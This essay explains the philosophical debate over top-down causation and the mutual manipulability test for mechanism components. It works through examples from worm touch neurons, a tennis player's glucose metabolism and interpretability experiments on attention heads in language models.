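# Interlevel Causation and Top-Down Experiments in Biology and Neural Networks

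## What a top-down experiment is and why it raises a puzzle

Interlevel causation is causation between what a whole system does and what its parts do. It could run from the parts to the whole or, in the "top-down" kind, from the whole to the parts. Philosophers and scientists have appealed to top-down causation since at least the 1920s. Many other philosophers think the idea makes no sense, because a whole is not separate enough from its parts to act on them. Yet scientists regularly run experiments that seem to demonstrate it. In a top-down experiment, a researcher gets a whole system to do something, or changes what it does, and records how the parts respond.

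Brain imaging is the most familiar case. A volunteer does a mental task in a PET or MRI scanner, and the researchers look for regions where blood flow changes with the task. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) uses neuroimaging as its example of changing the behavior of a whole and observing its parts.

Work on the roundworm *C. elegans* follows the same plan. If a researcher touches the front of the worm's body with a hair, the worm backs away. Six neurons sense gentle touch, and two of them, the left and right ALM neurons, serve the front of the body. A typical recording in the review *The diverse functions of the DEG/ENaC family* (2022) shows a brief surge of calcium, a sign of activity, in an ALM neuron during a one-second touch. In *On-chip functional neuroimaging with mechanical stimulation in Caenorhabditis elegans larvae* (2018), researchers drove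 a soft actuator against the front of young larvae at 15, 20 or 25 pounds per square inch, with seven to ten recordings at each pressure. Calcium peaks in the ALM neurons were higher at the highest pressure than at the lowest.

Language models allow the same kind of experiment. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on simple tasks in differently worded prompts and examined small internal parts called attention heads. Some of the heads' output, when translated into words, described the task. For a prompt that asked for the capital of Japan, certain heads yielded words like "cities".

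### Mechanisms and levels

A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organized so that they produce some phenomenon. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar minimal definition, which philosophers of different schools now share. A mechanism's behavior is what the whole does, and a component is a part whose activity contributes to that behavior. Organization lets the whole do what no part can do alone, as when one toothpick laid across another makes a lever.

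A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something. The worm has one mechanism for backing away from a touch and another for laying eggs, and a muscle cell may be a component of one but not the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends that research on neural networks start the same way, by characterizing the behavior before looking for the parts responsible.

Components often have mechanisms of their own, and the components of those mechanisms can have mechanisms too. Craver and Bechtel's example is the eye, which turns light into a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. Its lens focuses light on the retina, whose rods and cones convert it into nerve signals. Inside a rod, light changes a molecule called rhodopsin, which sets off a chain of reactions that lowers the concentration of a chemical messenger. Sodium channels then close, and the voltage across the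 cell's membrane shifts.

The rods' activity is part of the eye's activity, not a cause of it. Philosophers use the term "constitution" for this relation, in which the organized activities of the parts make up the behavior of the whole. Patricia Churchland found an example of constitution being confused with causation in a Betty Crocker cookbook. The cookbook correctly explains that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food, but then adds that the molecules rub together and produce heat by friction. The heat consists in the motion of the molecules and is not a separate effect of it.

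Constitution also defines "level" here. To be one level below a behavior is just to be a component that helps make it up. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, stresses that this ranking is local. There is no single "cellular level" to which all cells belong. A neuron in a rat's hippocampus is at a lower level than the rat's finding its way through a maze, provided the neuron contributes to it. The same neuron is neither above nor below the rat's kidney, because it doesn't contribute to what the kidney does.

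A difference in size is therefore a poor guide to whether causation crosses levels. A virus that kills a general is far smaller than she is, but Craver and Bechtel point out that it is not a component in any of the mechanisms that make her up. It harms her from outside, which is ordinary causation between two separate things. If she dies of a heart attack, one can properly ask whether a part has acted on its own whole, because her heart is a component of the mechanism that keeps her alive.

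### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Such a model takes in a text and, by the definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), returns a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

The network first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of simpler units, which transforms the list at each position separately. To update position *i*, a head computes a share for that position and for every earlier one, and the shares add up to 1. For each of these positions *j*, the head multiplies the share *a*ᵢⱼ by *v*ⱼ, a transformed version of the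 list there, and its output is the sum of these products. Saying that a head "attends" to a word means only that the word's share is large. The layer adds the head's output to the list at position *i*, and the next layer works on the result.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token.

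Weights are the numbers that training has set. They determine how each head computes its shares and what it passes on, and they stay fixed while the model processes a prompt. Activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from prompt to output, and they differ from prompt to prompt. So if a head's output changes when a researcher rewords the prompt, the head is the same but its input has changed.

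Recording an attention head means saving its output activations. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) did this at the last token of each prompt and used the results to predict how accurately people would reason about the same material. A common design, the prompt contrast, compares a model's activity on two prompts that differ in one chosen respect. For instance, *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) compared the activity of attention heads in a small model, OLMo-2 1B, under instructions to give an adjective's antonym or its comparative.

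The vocabulary of mechanisms carries over to language models fairly easily. Giving antonyms is a behavior of the whole model, and the attention heads that contribute to it are components, one level down. A head that makes no difference to this behavior is still part of the network, but it is not a component of the mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, similarly say that such research aims to link particular components and patterns of activation to specific capacities, as neuroscientists do for brains.

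### Experiments from above and from below

In a bottom-up experiment, the researcher stimulates, blocks or removes a component and records what the whole does. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates both kinds of experiment with the worm's touch response. A researcher can disable an ALM neuron, tap the worm's head and see whether the worm still backs away. She can also drive the neuron with an electric current, without touching the head, and see whether the worm backs away. Or she can tap the head and record the neuron, which is the top-down experiment. Chalfie and colleagues did the classic disabling experiments. They killed neurons with a laser and then tested how the worms responded to touch, as the review *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* (2013) recounts.

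Researchers have good reason to want evidence from both top-down and bottom-up experiments. The worm has another touch-sensitive neuron, PVM, with the same force-sensing ion channel as the ALM neurons. Someone who only touched worms and recorded neurons might well list PVM among the components of the touch response. But when researchers destroyed PVM with a laser, the response hardly changed. Because of this result, *Mechanosensory encoding of surface mechanics optimizes locomotion* (2026) questions what PVM is for. Craver's proposal, which he called mutual manipulability, builds on the practice of combining both kinds of experiment. Under this proposal, it is enough to establish that a part of the system is a component if changing the part's activity changes the behavior of the whole and changing the behavior of the whole changes the part's activity.

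Research on language models also pairs recording with intervention. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies prompts that contain an empty "think" block, a place for written-out reasoning. Information from the block can reach the model's response only through attention. The researchers first recorded how strongly each attention head attends to the block and found the attention highly concentrated in a few heads. To test whether those heads made a difference, they kept the prompt the same and cut the attention to the block in just those heads, using randomly chosen heads for comparison. They concluded that a change reinforcement learning (training by reward) had made in the model's responses passes through the heads that attend to the block.

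### What counts as an intervention

Experiments in either direction look like ordinary tests of cause and effect, in which researchers change one thing and see whether another changes. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on that practice. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause the storm, even if it predicts it well.

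The theory depends on what counts as an intervention, which is meant to be a surgical change that can affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that a manipulation must meet. It must completely control X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect X. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route. And it must not change any cause of Y that isn't on the path through X.

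The placebo effect shows how easily a manipulation can fail. Suppose a doctor gives patients a new drug and they recover faster than patients who received nothing. The doctor has certainly changed whether the patients take the drug, and recovery has changed too. But perhaps the drug is useless and the patients improved because someone was treating them. In that case the doctor's act reached recovery by a path that bypasses the drug. It was not an intervention on the drug with respect to recovery, and it gives no evidence that the drug works. (Drug trials give the comparison group a dummy pill for this reason.)

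The words "with respect to" matter because an intervention on X is always relative to a particular effect. The same act can be a valid intervention on X with respect to one effect but not another.

### Three claims that cannot all hold

Suppose that when a researcher taps a worm, the worm backs away and one of its ALM neurons fires. If the tap is an intervention on the worm's behavior and changes the neuron's activity, Woodward's theory seems to imply that the behavior caused the neuron to fire, even though the firing is part of the behavior.

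Most accounts of causation rule this out. David Lewis held that a cause and its effect must be distinct events that do not overlap, so saying a whole sentence does not cause the saying of its first half. Krickel, in *Making Sense of Interlevel Causation in Mechanisms from a Metaphysical Perspective*, summarizes the reasoning in what she calls the Metaphysical Argument. Anything one level down in a mechanism is a part of what is above it, and nothing can be a cause or an effect of its own parts, so there is no causation between the levels.

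Craver and Bechtel give further arguments, which vary in strength. Some philosophers think causation is the transfer of something physical, such as energy. A whole cannot transfer energy to its parts, because it already has whatever energy they have. Craver and Bechtel admit that this view of causation is a minority one. Timing is a more general worry. If the whole and the part act on each other at the same moment, each has to be in place before the other can be. A delay would break the circle but leave a problem about direction. Causes normally produce their effects and not the other way round. For example, the height of the sun fixes the length of a shadow, but nobody can raise the sun by lengthening the shadow. Between a mechanism and its components, however, manipulation works both ways, and the paired experiments on the worm rely on this. Craver and Bechtel do not think any of these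 arguments is decisive. The argument from overlap seems the hardest to escape, because it needs no particular theory of what passes between cause and effect.

Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, put the difficulty in the form of an inconsistent triad, a set of three claims that cannot all be true. In plain words they are:

- If an intervention on one thing changes another, the one is a cause of the other.
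- Top-down experiments intervene on the behavior of wholes and thereby change the activity of their components.
- The behavior of a whole does not cause changes in its own components.

Any two of these claims rule out the third, and each has solid support: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's account of how scientists find components, and the arguments against interlevel causation. Romero himself thinks the conflict is only apparent. Craver and Bechtel deny that wholes act causally on their parts and explain top-down effects as constitution combined with ordinary causation between parts. Some critics of mutual manipulability deny that anyone can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini reject the repair to mutual manipulability that Craver, Glennan and Povich offered in 2021.

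All three claims are hard to give up. Without the link between intervention and causation, a successful experiment no longer shows that one thing causes another, and drug trials rely on that link as much as neuroscience does. Someone who denies that top-down experiments intervene on wholes has to say what the researcher manipulates when she taps the worm, if not its behavior. Someone who accepts that wholes act on their parts has to say that the worm's backing away made the ALM neuron fire, although the neuron fires before the worm starts to move.

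## How a tennis match changes a player's glucose metabolism

Craver and Bechtel maintain that the behavior of a whole does not cause changes in its own components, so they have to explain why it so often seems to. They find this appearance strongest in the example of a tennis match. A man called Hal walks onto the court and serves, and very soon his muscle cells take in more glucose from the blood and start breaking it down. Most people would say this happened because Hal started to play tennis. Playing tennis is something the whole man does, and the work of his muscle cells is part of it, so a whole seems to have caused a change in its own parts.

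### From the first serve to the glucose

The chemistry depends on ATP, a molecule that holds energy in a form cells can use. When a cell uses that energy, the ATP loses one of its three phosphate groups and becomes ADP. Cells rebuild some of their ATP through glycolysis, a chain of reactions that breaks glucose down. Late in the chain, a compound called 1,3-diphosphoglycerate passes a phosphate to ADP, turning it back into ATP. If there is little ADP to receive the phosphate, this reaction slows, and the earlier ones slow too.

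When Hal begins to play, nerve signals reach his muscles. The muscle cells break down ATP in order to contract, and ADP builds up. With more ADP available, the late reaction can run faster, which lets the reactions before it proceed. In the first reaction, a new glucose molecule receives a phosphate from another ATP molecule, and the cell begins to break it down. Craver and Bechtel offer this only as an outline. A physiologist would add more steps, such as the movement of glucose transporters to the surface of the muscle cells, but each would still be an ordinary case of one thing acting on another.

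The translation adds a single non-causal link to this chain:

| Link | Relation |
|---|---|
| Signals at the junctions between nerve and muscle are part of Hal's playing | constitution |
| The signals make muscle cells contract and turn ATP into ADP | causation |
| The extra ADP lets glycolysis run faster | causation |
| Faster glycolysis brings more glucose into use | causation |

Only the first link joins a part to the whole. Hal's nerve signals are part of his playing, so they do not cause it as a separate event. In every later link, one part affects another. Let W be the behavior of the whole, and let *a* and *b* be the activities of two of its components. "W changed *b*" is then short for "*a* is part of W, and *a* caused *b*." Craver and Bechtel call this combination of a part-whole relation and causation a mechanistically mediated effect. The case is puzzling only because the glucose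 use, *b*, is also part of W, since it helps to keep Hal playing.

Craver and Bechtel do not object to saying that the match raised Hal's glucose use, as long as the sentence is shorthand for a chain like this one. They are suspicious only of top-down causes that nobody can describe in this way, and they leave it to people who believe in such causes to explain what those causes involve.

### Passengers and working parts

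Some parts change with the whole simply because they are carried along with it. In Craver and Bechtel's example, Ignatius pushes a cart full of hotdogs to a street corner, and the hotdogs arrive with it, along with their molecules and atoms. Nobody needs a special influence of the cart on its contents to explain this, because the contents were part of what Ignatius moved. One could ask why the hotdogs came along when a neutrino in the cart might not have, and the answer would mention the walls of the cart pressing on the hotdogs, but Ignatius is still the one moving them. The philosopher Lindley Darden suggested a biological example, the genes that are carried along when a dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart.

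When Hal runs to the net, his muscle cells are carried along with him, like the hotdogs in Ignatius's cart. But if a friend pushed him around the court in a wheelchair, his cells would cover the same distance and burn hardly any extra glucose. They burn more when he plays because their activity is part of his playing. Craver and Bechtel describe such parts as "enlisted" in the activity. The hotdogs move simply because they are in the cart and Ignatius moves it. Explaining a change in an enlisted part also requires describing the causes inside the whole, which is where most of the biology is.

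The same method works from the bottom up. When the general has her heart attack, her heart stops supplying oxygen and nutrients to her other tissues, and they stop functioning. These steps involve causation between parts. When enough of her bodily functions have failed, she is dead. Her death consists in those failures and is not a further event that they cause. Constitution therefore comes at the end of the chain, whereas in Hal's case it comes at the start, where the description passes from the whole to a part.

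### Four reasons against interlevel causes

Being able to translate the original sentence does not show that it is wrong. Craver and Bechtel rely on the arguments from overlap, transfer, timing and direction to show that it is wrong when taken literally, and Hal's match is a good case for testing those arguments.

Their main argument, the argument from overlap, rests on the rule that causes and effects must be distinct. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, required "nonimplication" as well as an absence of overlap. Speaking does not cause speaking loudly, for instance, because nobody can speak loudly without speaking. Biologists seem to follow the rule. A change in the shape of rhodopsin causes the electrical signal in a rod cell, but biologists do not call it a cause of the eye's conversion of light into signals, because the change is a stage of that conversion. Hal's glucose use is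 likewise part of his playing, so by this rule neither can cause the other.

But Lewis required distinctness only for direct causal dependence, not for causation in general, so an event can cause itself by way of a second event distinct from it. His postscript to *Causation* gives the example of a howling sound system, in which the sound in the air sustains the signal in the wires and the signal sustains the sound. Each part of the howl except the last causes a later part, so the howl causes itself "piecemeal", though only in a derivative sense. Lewis thought that talk of causes in history might often be like this, as when a depression causes a wave of bankruptcies. Hal's match fits the pattern well, because early parts of the playing cause later parts, including the extra glucose use. So although the argument from distinctness relies on Lewis more than on any other philosopher, his view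 allows a sense in which the match did raise Hal's glucose use, and that sense is very close to the one the translation gives.

Krickel draws a bolder conclusion. Hal's playing has stages, and his opening serve is over before his body uses much of the extra glucose. Because the serve and that later glucose use do not overlap, the first can cause the second even by a strict standard, and the serve is still something the whole man does. To count this as interlevel causation, Krickel extends the definition of levels so that a component ranks below both the whole behavior and each of its stages. She argues that a behavior is its stages in order, so it would be odd for a component to rank below all of them together but not below each. She argues in the same way that the general's heart attack can literally cause his death if death is the last stage of dying. Craver and Bechtel could accept every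 causal fact here and still reject the new definition, because they define levels by parthood and the later glucose use is not part of the earlier serve. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "level", but Krickel's argument shows that interlevel causation can be safely ruled out only for wholes and parts that overlap in time.

The argument from transfer draws on theories such as Wesley Salmon's, in which a cause passes on a mark, and Phil Dowe's, in which it passes on a conserved quantity such as charge. In Hal's muscles, phosphate passes from molecule to molecule, always between parts, as one would expect from the translation. But the general's heart attack fits such theories badly. Her tissues die because her heart stops sending them oxygen, and nothing passes from a stopped heart to a kidney. Craver and Bechtel count that as ordinary causation between parts, so they can hardly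 require every cause to involve transfer, and they do not try to. Dowe meant his account only for physical causation.

The argument from timing, which comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, looks sound, but the circle it describes arises only if whole and part influence each other without delay. Hal's playing raises his glucose use a little later, and the glucose then supplies energy for further playing. This loop runs over time, as a thermostat's does, so it isn't paradoxical.

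Constitution would explain why a whole and its components depend on each other, because a change in the parts is already a change in the whole. But loops of ordinary causation also produce mutual dependence. In Lewis's howling system, the sound depends on the signal and the signal depends on the sound, yet each step in the loop has its own direction. If a drug blocked glycolysis in Hal's muscles, he would presumably slow down after some minutes, not at the instant the reaction stopped. Dependence with such a lag looks more like a causal loop than like constitution, so the argument from direction is perhaps the weakest of the four.

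Craver and Bechtel call none of these arguments decisive. They concede that a determined opponent could reshape the concept of causation to avoid them all, or deny that there is a single concept to appeal to. But they argue that interlevel causes would conflict with many central ideas about causation and add nothing, since the translation does everything anyone wanted them for. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether the translation works.

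### Whether "the same level" can be defined

Craver and Bechtel say that causation is always *intra*level, meaning that it stays within one level. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, doubts that this phrase has a workable meaning. His best example comes from the retina. When a rod cell signals to the next cell in line, a bipolar cell, glutamate molecules leave small packets in the rod and attach to binding sites on the bipolar cell's receptors. This is a clear case of causation. But the glutamate is a component of the packets and the binding sites are components of the receptors, and Craver and Bechtel hold that the components of two different components are neither at the same level nor at different ones. So on their account, the glutamate should not be able to act on the binding sites.

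Under Craver's partial criterion, two things are at the same level only if both are components of one mechanism and neither is a component of the other. If this condition is also sufficient, a cell is at the same level as the molecules inside its neighbor, and as the parts of those molecules. The rule could be limited to direct components, those that do not belong to the mechanism by way of another component. The light-catching segment of a rod cell would then be at the same level as a single sodium ion, although the segment is at least ten million times the size of the ion.

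Hal's chain has the same flaw. It starts at the junctions between nerve and muscle, which are elaborate structures, and ends with single molecules inside muscle cells. There is no obvious reason to place the two on the same level. Craver and Bechtel themselves mention in a note that the match involves a hierarchy of moving the arms, contracting the muscles, metabolizing glucose and adding phosphate to an enzyme.

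According to Eronen, Craver has replied that he no longer thinks a criterion for sameness of level is necessary, as long as one can tell when things are at different levels. Eronen doubts that talk of levels makes sense on those terms. Craver and Bechtel use the word "level" constantly, but their argument doesn't need it. The translation requires only that in each causal link neither thing is part of the other. Hal's nerve signals and glucose molecules meet this condition, as do the glutamate and its binding site. Eronen should accept the condition, since he also rejects causation from a whole to its parts and thinks it wrong to say that the retina as a whole causes one of its rods to fire. He would replace levels with the plainer notions of composition and scale, and he allows that Craver and Bechtel's main point may amount to much the same thing.

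### Whether constitution leaves room for a further cause

Amin (2024), in *The Philosopher's Error*, disputes the conclusion that Eronen shares with Craver and Bechtel. If the work of Hal's muscles partly makes up his playing, the two stand in a non-causal relation, but this does not rule out other relations between them, just as two cousins can also be business partners. Amin argues that constitution settles what belongs to a whole, and that philosophers have wrongly treated it as a complete account of how the whole and its parts can be related. Haddad, in *Demystifying Downward Causation in Biology*, similarly traces the standard objections to an assumption about compositional hierarchies. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defends downward causation differently, by testing whether variables, rather than things, are distinct.

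For his positive case, Amin uses Lauren Ross's idea of a causal constraint, a factor that limits a process but doesn't trigger it. For example, moving a river's banks changes its flow, so on an interventionist theory the banks count as a cause of the flow. Amin observes that constraints are present throughout the process and that influence can run both ways, which are the same features that were supposed to disqualify constitution as a kind of causation.

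Amin's main example is the connectome, the network of physical connections in the brain. Weninger and colleagues (2022) estimated how much energy it would take to drive a brain from one pattern of activity to another. They compared a model of the real network with a randomized one that kept features such as the distribution of connection strengths. The transitions took less energy with the real wiring, especially transitions to statistically rare patterns, which count as rich in information. Amin concludes that the connectome, a higher-level entity, acts on the lower-level mechanisms that constitute it.

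Amin is right that constitution excludes causation only given a further premise, such as Lewis's requirement of distinctness, and an opponent may reject that premise. The connectome is a weaker example. Amin accepts Ross's view that a constraint is external to the process it limits. Wiring affects activity but does not consist of it, so the two look distinct enough for ordinary causation. Similarly, the build of Hal's muscles limits how fast they can burn glucose, but it is distinct from his playing. Amin needs a case in which an activity helps make up a whole and also depends causally on that whole, together with a way to tell the two relations apart.

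Amin wants to add causation to constitution, whereas Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the 2021 revision of mutual manipulability by Craver, Glennan and Povich leaves no constitution beyond causation. Under the revision, a component is whatever lies on a causal path between a mechanism's input and its output. If Şerban is right, the experiments support the table's three causal rows but give no separate support to the first row. Something must still link "playing tennis" with "signals at nerve-muscle junctions". This link cannot be causal, because the playing is not a further event that the signals bring about. It may depend more on what "playing tennis" means than on any experiment.

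### What "he started to play" explains

Even if every causal link runs between parts, the everyday answer may explain something that the chemistry doesn't. The chain in the table accounts for one muscle cell, and it would run in much the same way if a cramp had set off the nerve. It doesn't explain why cells in Hal's calves, shoulder and forearm all increased their glucose use together, just as his breathing quickened, but the fact that he started to play does.

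Craver and Bechtel can reply that the translation keeps this information, because its first link places the signals within an episode of tennis. They see nothing mysterious in citing a higher-level change to explain a lower-level one, but they deny that such an explanation reports an additional cause.

The translation is in one respect more exact than the description of the whole. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, cites Blanchard's worry about "over-inclusion", the mistake of crediting a whole with causal abilities that only some of its parts have. Hal's playing includes keeping score, which does nothing to the glucose in his calves, whereas the nerve signals do affect it. Over a long match, however, the description of the whole is more useful. How much glucose his legs use depends on how far he runs, which depends on where his opponent hits the ball, what Hal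 sees and which shots he thinks are worth chasing. A complete list of his nerve signals would determine the amount but obscure how it depends on these factors. Knowing who he is playing tomorrow would be more help in predicting how much glucose he will use. That is a good reason to keep the description of the whole, but it is no reason to believe in an extra cause.

Hal's decision to play raises a separate difficulty. Kistler (2007), in *Mechanisms and Downward Causation*, points out that a decision does not constitute the processes in muscle cells, so constitution cannot explain how it influences them. He suggests that the decision acts as a global constraint. Microscopic laws govern the cells and the glucose molecules in detail, but what happens must be compatible with the action that the decision causes. Craver and Bechtel could give a simpler answer. If the decision consists in activity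 in Hal's brain, that activity can cause the nerve signals in the ordinary way, and nothing in the muscles has to be part of the decision.

This answer assumes that decisions have mechanisms. Craver and Bechtel state a similar assumption when they discuss the film *Citizen Kane*, in which a boy loses his mother and his sled at once. The loss leaves a lasting trace in his synapses, which they explain as a mechanistically mediated effect, on the supposition that memories with meaning have mechanisms. They add that someone who rejects this supposition also rejects the idea that the memory is at a higher mechanistic level than the neurons, so for that person the problem of causation between such levels does not arise.

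Another gap in Craver and Bechtel's account has proved harder to close. In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, Bechtel (2017) admits that examples like the tennis match "fail to bring out in what sense higher-levels are involved". If all the causal interactions are among nerve signals, ATP and glucose, Hal's playing could be just a name for a collection of those events. Some critics conclude that the account leaves causation only at the lowest level. Bechtel now thinks it is not enough to answer that the parts constitute the whole, because he and Craver never specified what parts must be like to constitute a mechanism. The omission is easy to miss with a tennis player, because Hal's skin seems to mark where the whole begins and ends, but most mechanisms inside a cell have no such boundary.

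## What is manipulated when a worm is touched on the head

Craver set out mutual manipulability, his test for components, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). The test does not rely on a visible boundary such as a tennis player's skin. Half of it concerns top-down experiments, and critics argued that no experiment could satisfy that half. The reply to them depends on what a researcher manipulates when she taps a worm on the head.

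Let ψ stand for what the whole does and φ for what one of its parts does. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich take ψ to be the worm's touch response and φ to be the firing of ALML, the left of its two ALM neurons. The criterion counts φ as a component of ψ if the part lies within the whole, some ideal intervention on φ changes ψ, and some ideal intervention on ψ changes φ. An ideal intervention meets Woodward's conditions, so it can change the effect only through the variable it manipulates. The last condition, the top-down half, requires that when an ideal intervention sets ψ to a value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁) for some function g.

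Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, uses a bicycle to show why the top-down half matters. Loosened mudguards can get in the way of the brake calipers and stop the bicycle from braking properly. Changing the mudguards can therefore change the braking, yet nobody would list them as components of the braking mechanism. The top-down half excludes them because squeezing the brake lever moves the cables but does not loosen the mudguards.

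### Why the top-down half looked impossible

The best-known objection comes from Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016). It starts by assuming that what a whole does cannot change unless the activity of at least one of its parts changes too, though a part can change without any difference to the whole. Hardly anyone in the debate disputes this assumption, which philosophers express by saying that the behavior of the whole "supervenes" on the activities of the parts.

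Now suppose that a researcher does something that changes the worm's touch response. Because the response cannot change on its own, her act must also change the activity of some part. Say the part is ALML. There are three ways to draw the causal arrows:

- researcher's act → touch response → ALML fires
- researcher's act → ALML fires → touch response
- researcher's act → touch response, and separately, researcher's act → ALML fires

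The first two diagrams contain a causal arrow between a whole and its own part, which most philosophers of mechanisms rule out. In the remaining diagram, two separate arrows make the researcher's act a common cause of the response and the neuron's firing. Her act therefore reaches the neuron, ALML, by a route that bypasses the response, so it is not an ideal intervention on the response with respect to the neuron. The same is true if ALML is further down the chain, because her act then changes some other part, which changes ALML, and the route still bypasses the response.

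Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate the argument with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. In the folding, certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. By their argument, touching the leaves is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release, and so is anything else that makes the plant fold. On this view, the touch only seems to affect the cells by manipulating the whole plant.

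In a drug trial, a placebo removes a bypass like this. But Craver and colleagues observe that with a whole and its parts, the bypass is unavoidable, however well the experiment is designed. Bottom-up experiments avoid the problem because a researcher can silence a neuron without directly changing anything else.

How serious this problem is depends on how one reads the criterion. Baumgartner and Gebharter take mutual manipulability to be both necessary and sufficient for being a component, which implies that nothing is a component of anything. Craver and colleagues insist that Craver offered only a sufficient condition. On that reading the result is less absurd but hardly better, because no part could ever meet the condition.

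Some philosophers have tried to keep the top-down half by changing the theory around it. Leuridan accepts that whole and part are causally related, which commits him to causal loops in which the two influence each other at the same instant. Woodward has relaxed his conditions so that an intervention on a whole may also change its parts. The tap then counts as an intervention on the touch response, but since ALML fires, the theory now implies that the response caused the firing, which defenders of mechanisms wanted to avoid. Kästner, in *Fixing Interventionism*, instead weakens the inference, so that successful manipulation shows that one thing depends on another, but the dependence need not be causal. That is consistent, but a researcher would then need some other way to tell causes from components.

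Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, thinks part of the trouble comes from an unusual picture of experiments. Woodward's definition requires the researcher to hold all other relevant variables fixed, but nobody can change a whole while holding its parts fixed. Biomedical researchers more often compare two similar groups, such as tapped and untapped worms, and they need not hold the background fixed or even know what it contains. This design doesn't show which of the changes made by the tap produced the result, and Baetu grants that only further information about the world can settle that. But he notes that a controlled experiment can still show that an intervention made the difference, even when nobody knows exactly what it affected. All sides can therefore agree that the tap made ALML fire.

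### From the tap to the backward movement

Craver and colleagues build their reply on this point. Of Romero's three claims, they give up the one that top-down experiments intervene on wholes. They redescribe the touch response as a process with a beginning and an end. It begins with an input, the tap on the head, and ends with an output, the backward movement. In between comes a series of activities in neurons and muscles, and the response is nothing more than this organized series. They can then add a fourth diagram to the three that Baumgartner and Gebharter considered:

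- researcher's act → tap on the head → … → ALML fires → … → backward movement

The new diagram looks much like the rejected one, in which ALML's firing causes the touch response, but its last item is the worm's backward movement. The firing cannot cause the touch response because it is part of that response. The backward movement can be an ordinary effect of the firing because it happens later and does not include the firing. Every other arrow in the new diagram also joins two events that do not overlap.

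The researcher who touches the worm's head manipulates the input condition. Craver and colleagues place the input and the output outside the process, so they treat neither as being at a higher or lower level than the neuron. The experiment is still top-down in a loose sense, because the researcher gets the whole worm to respond and observes what happens inside it.

They call the revised criterion "matched interlevel experiments". It has two bottom-up conditions, one top-down condition and a requirement that the results match. Together the four are enough to show that ALML's firing is a component of the touch response:

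| Condition | What the researcher does | What she has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, inhibiting | Taps the head while keeping ALML from firing | The worm does not back up, or backs up differently |
| Bottom-up, exciting | Makes ALML fire without a tap | The worm backs up |
| Top-down | Taps the head and records ALML | ALML fires and the worm backs up |
| Matching | Compares ALML's activity across the experiments | The activity is of the same kind and in overlapping ranges |

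The top-down condition involves three variables, whereas the old one had two. In a top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm herself, so she learns that the tap drives the neuron on occasions when the tap also produces the backward movement. Bottom-up experiments test whether the neuron contributes to that movement. Craver and colleagues therefore consider it a half-truth to call top-down experiments merely correlational, as people often do on the grounds that they show only that a neuron is active while the animal does something.

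The matching requirement guards against joining two causal links that do not belong together. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill it (excitotoxicity). Brushing cannot kill the neuron, because the firing rates it produces are far below the harmful ones, but someone who combined the two facts might conclude that it does so by making the neuron fire. Two activities can also differ in kind. If a tap produces bursts that rise and fall, and a researcher then drives the neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second, she may record both as "activation" although the neuron has done two different things. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough.

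All these experiments are evidence for what Craver and colleagues call causal betweenness. ALML's firing is a component because the tap helps to produce it and it helps to produce the backward movement. Hans Reichenbach tried to define betweenness by probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B). This means that C is more likely given B than given A, and that once B has happened, A makes no further difference to the probability of C. Wesley Salmon objected that an event can help to produce an outcome while making it less likely, as when a shot at goal bounces off the referee's head and still goes in. The worm also seems to be a problem for the definition, because a tap excites the right ALM neuron too and so can still make a difference to the movement after ALML has fired. Craver and colleagues instead require a continuous productive process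 from input to output, though they do not settle what production is.

Baumgartner and Casini have found a gap between this idea and the criterion. Their abstract example can be adapted to the worm. Suppose the worm can be in any of three states, and a tap can also reach the muscles by a route that avoids ALML. In state 1, ALML fires whether or not anyone taps the worm, and the worm backs up only if both ALML and the other route are active. In state 2, ALML alone can set off the movement, but a tap does not reach ALML. In state 3, a tap makes ALML fire, but the movement depends entirely on the other route. A researcher who happened to run the inhibiting experiment in state 1, the exciting one in state 2 and the top-down one in state 3 would get all the required results, and the neuron's activity would match across the experiments. Yet a tap does not move the worm by way of ALML in any of the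 states.

The example is contrived, but animals do change state, and labs run their experiments on different days and different worms. A fairly simple remedy is to keep the worm in one state, block the other route and check whether the tap still affects the movement. Adding this test amends the criterion more than it refutes it, although Craver and colleagues presented their four conditions as sufficient.

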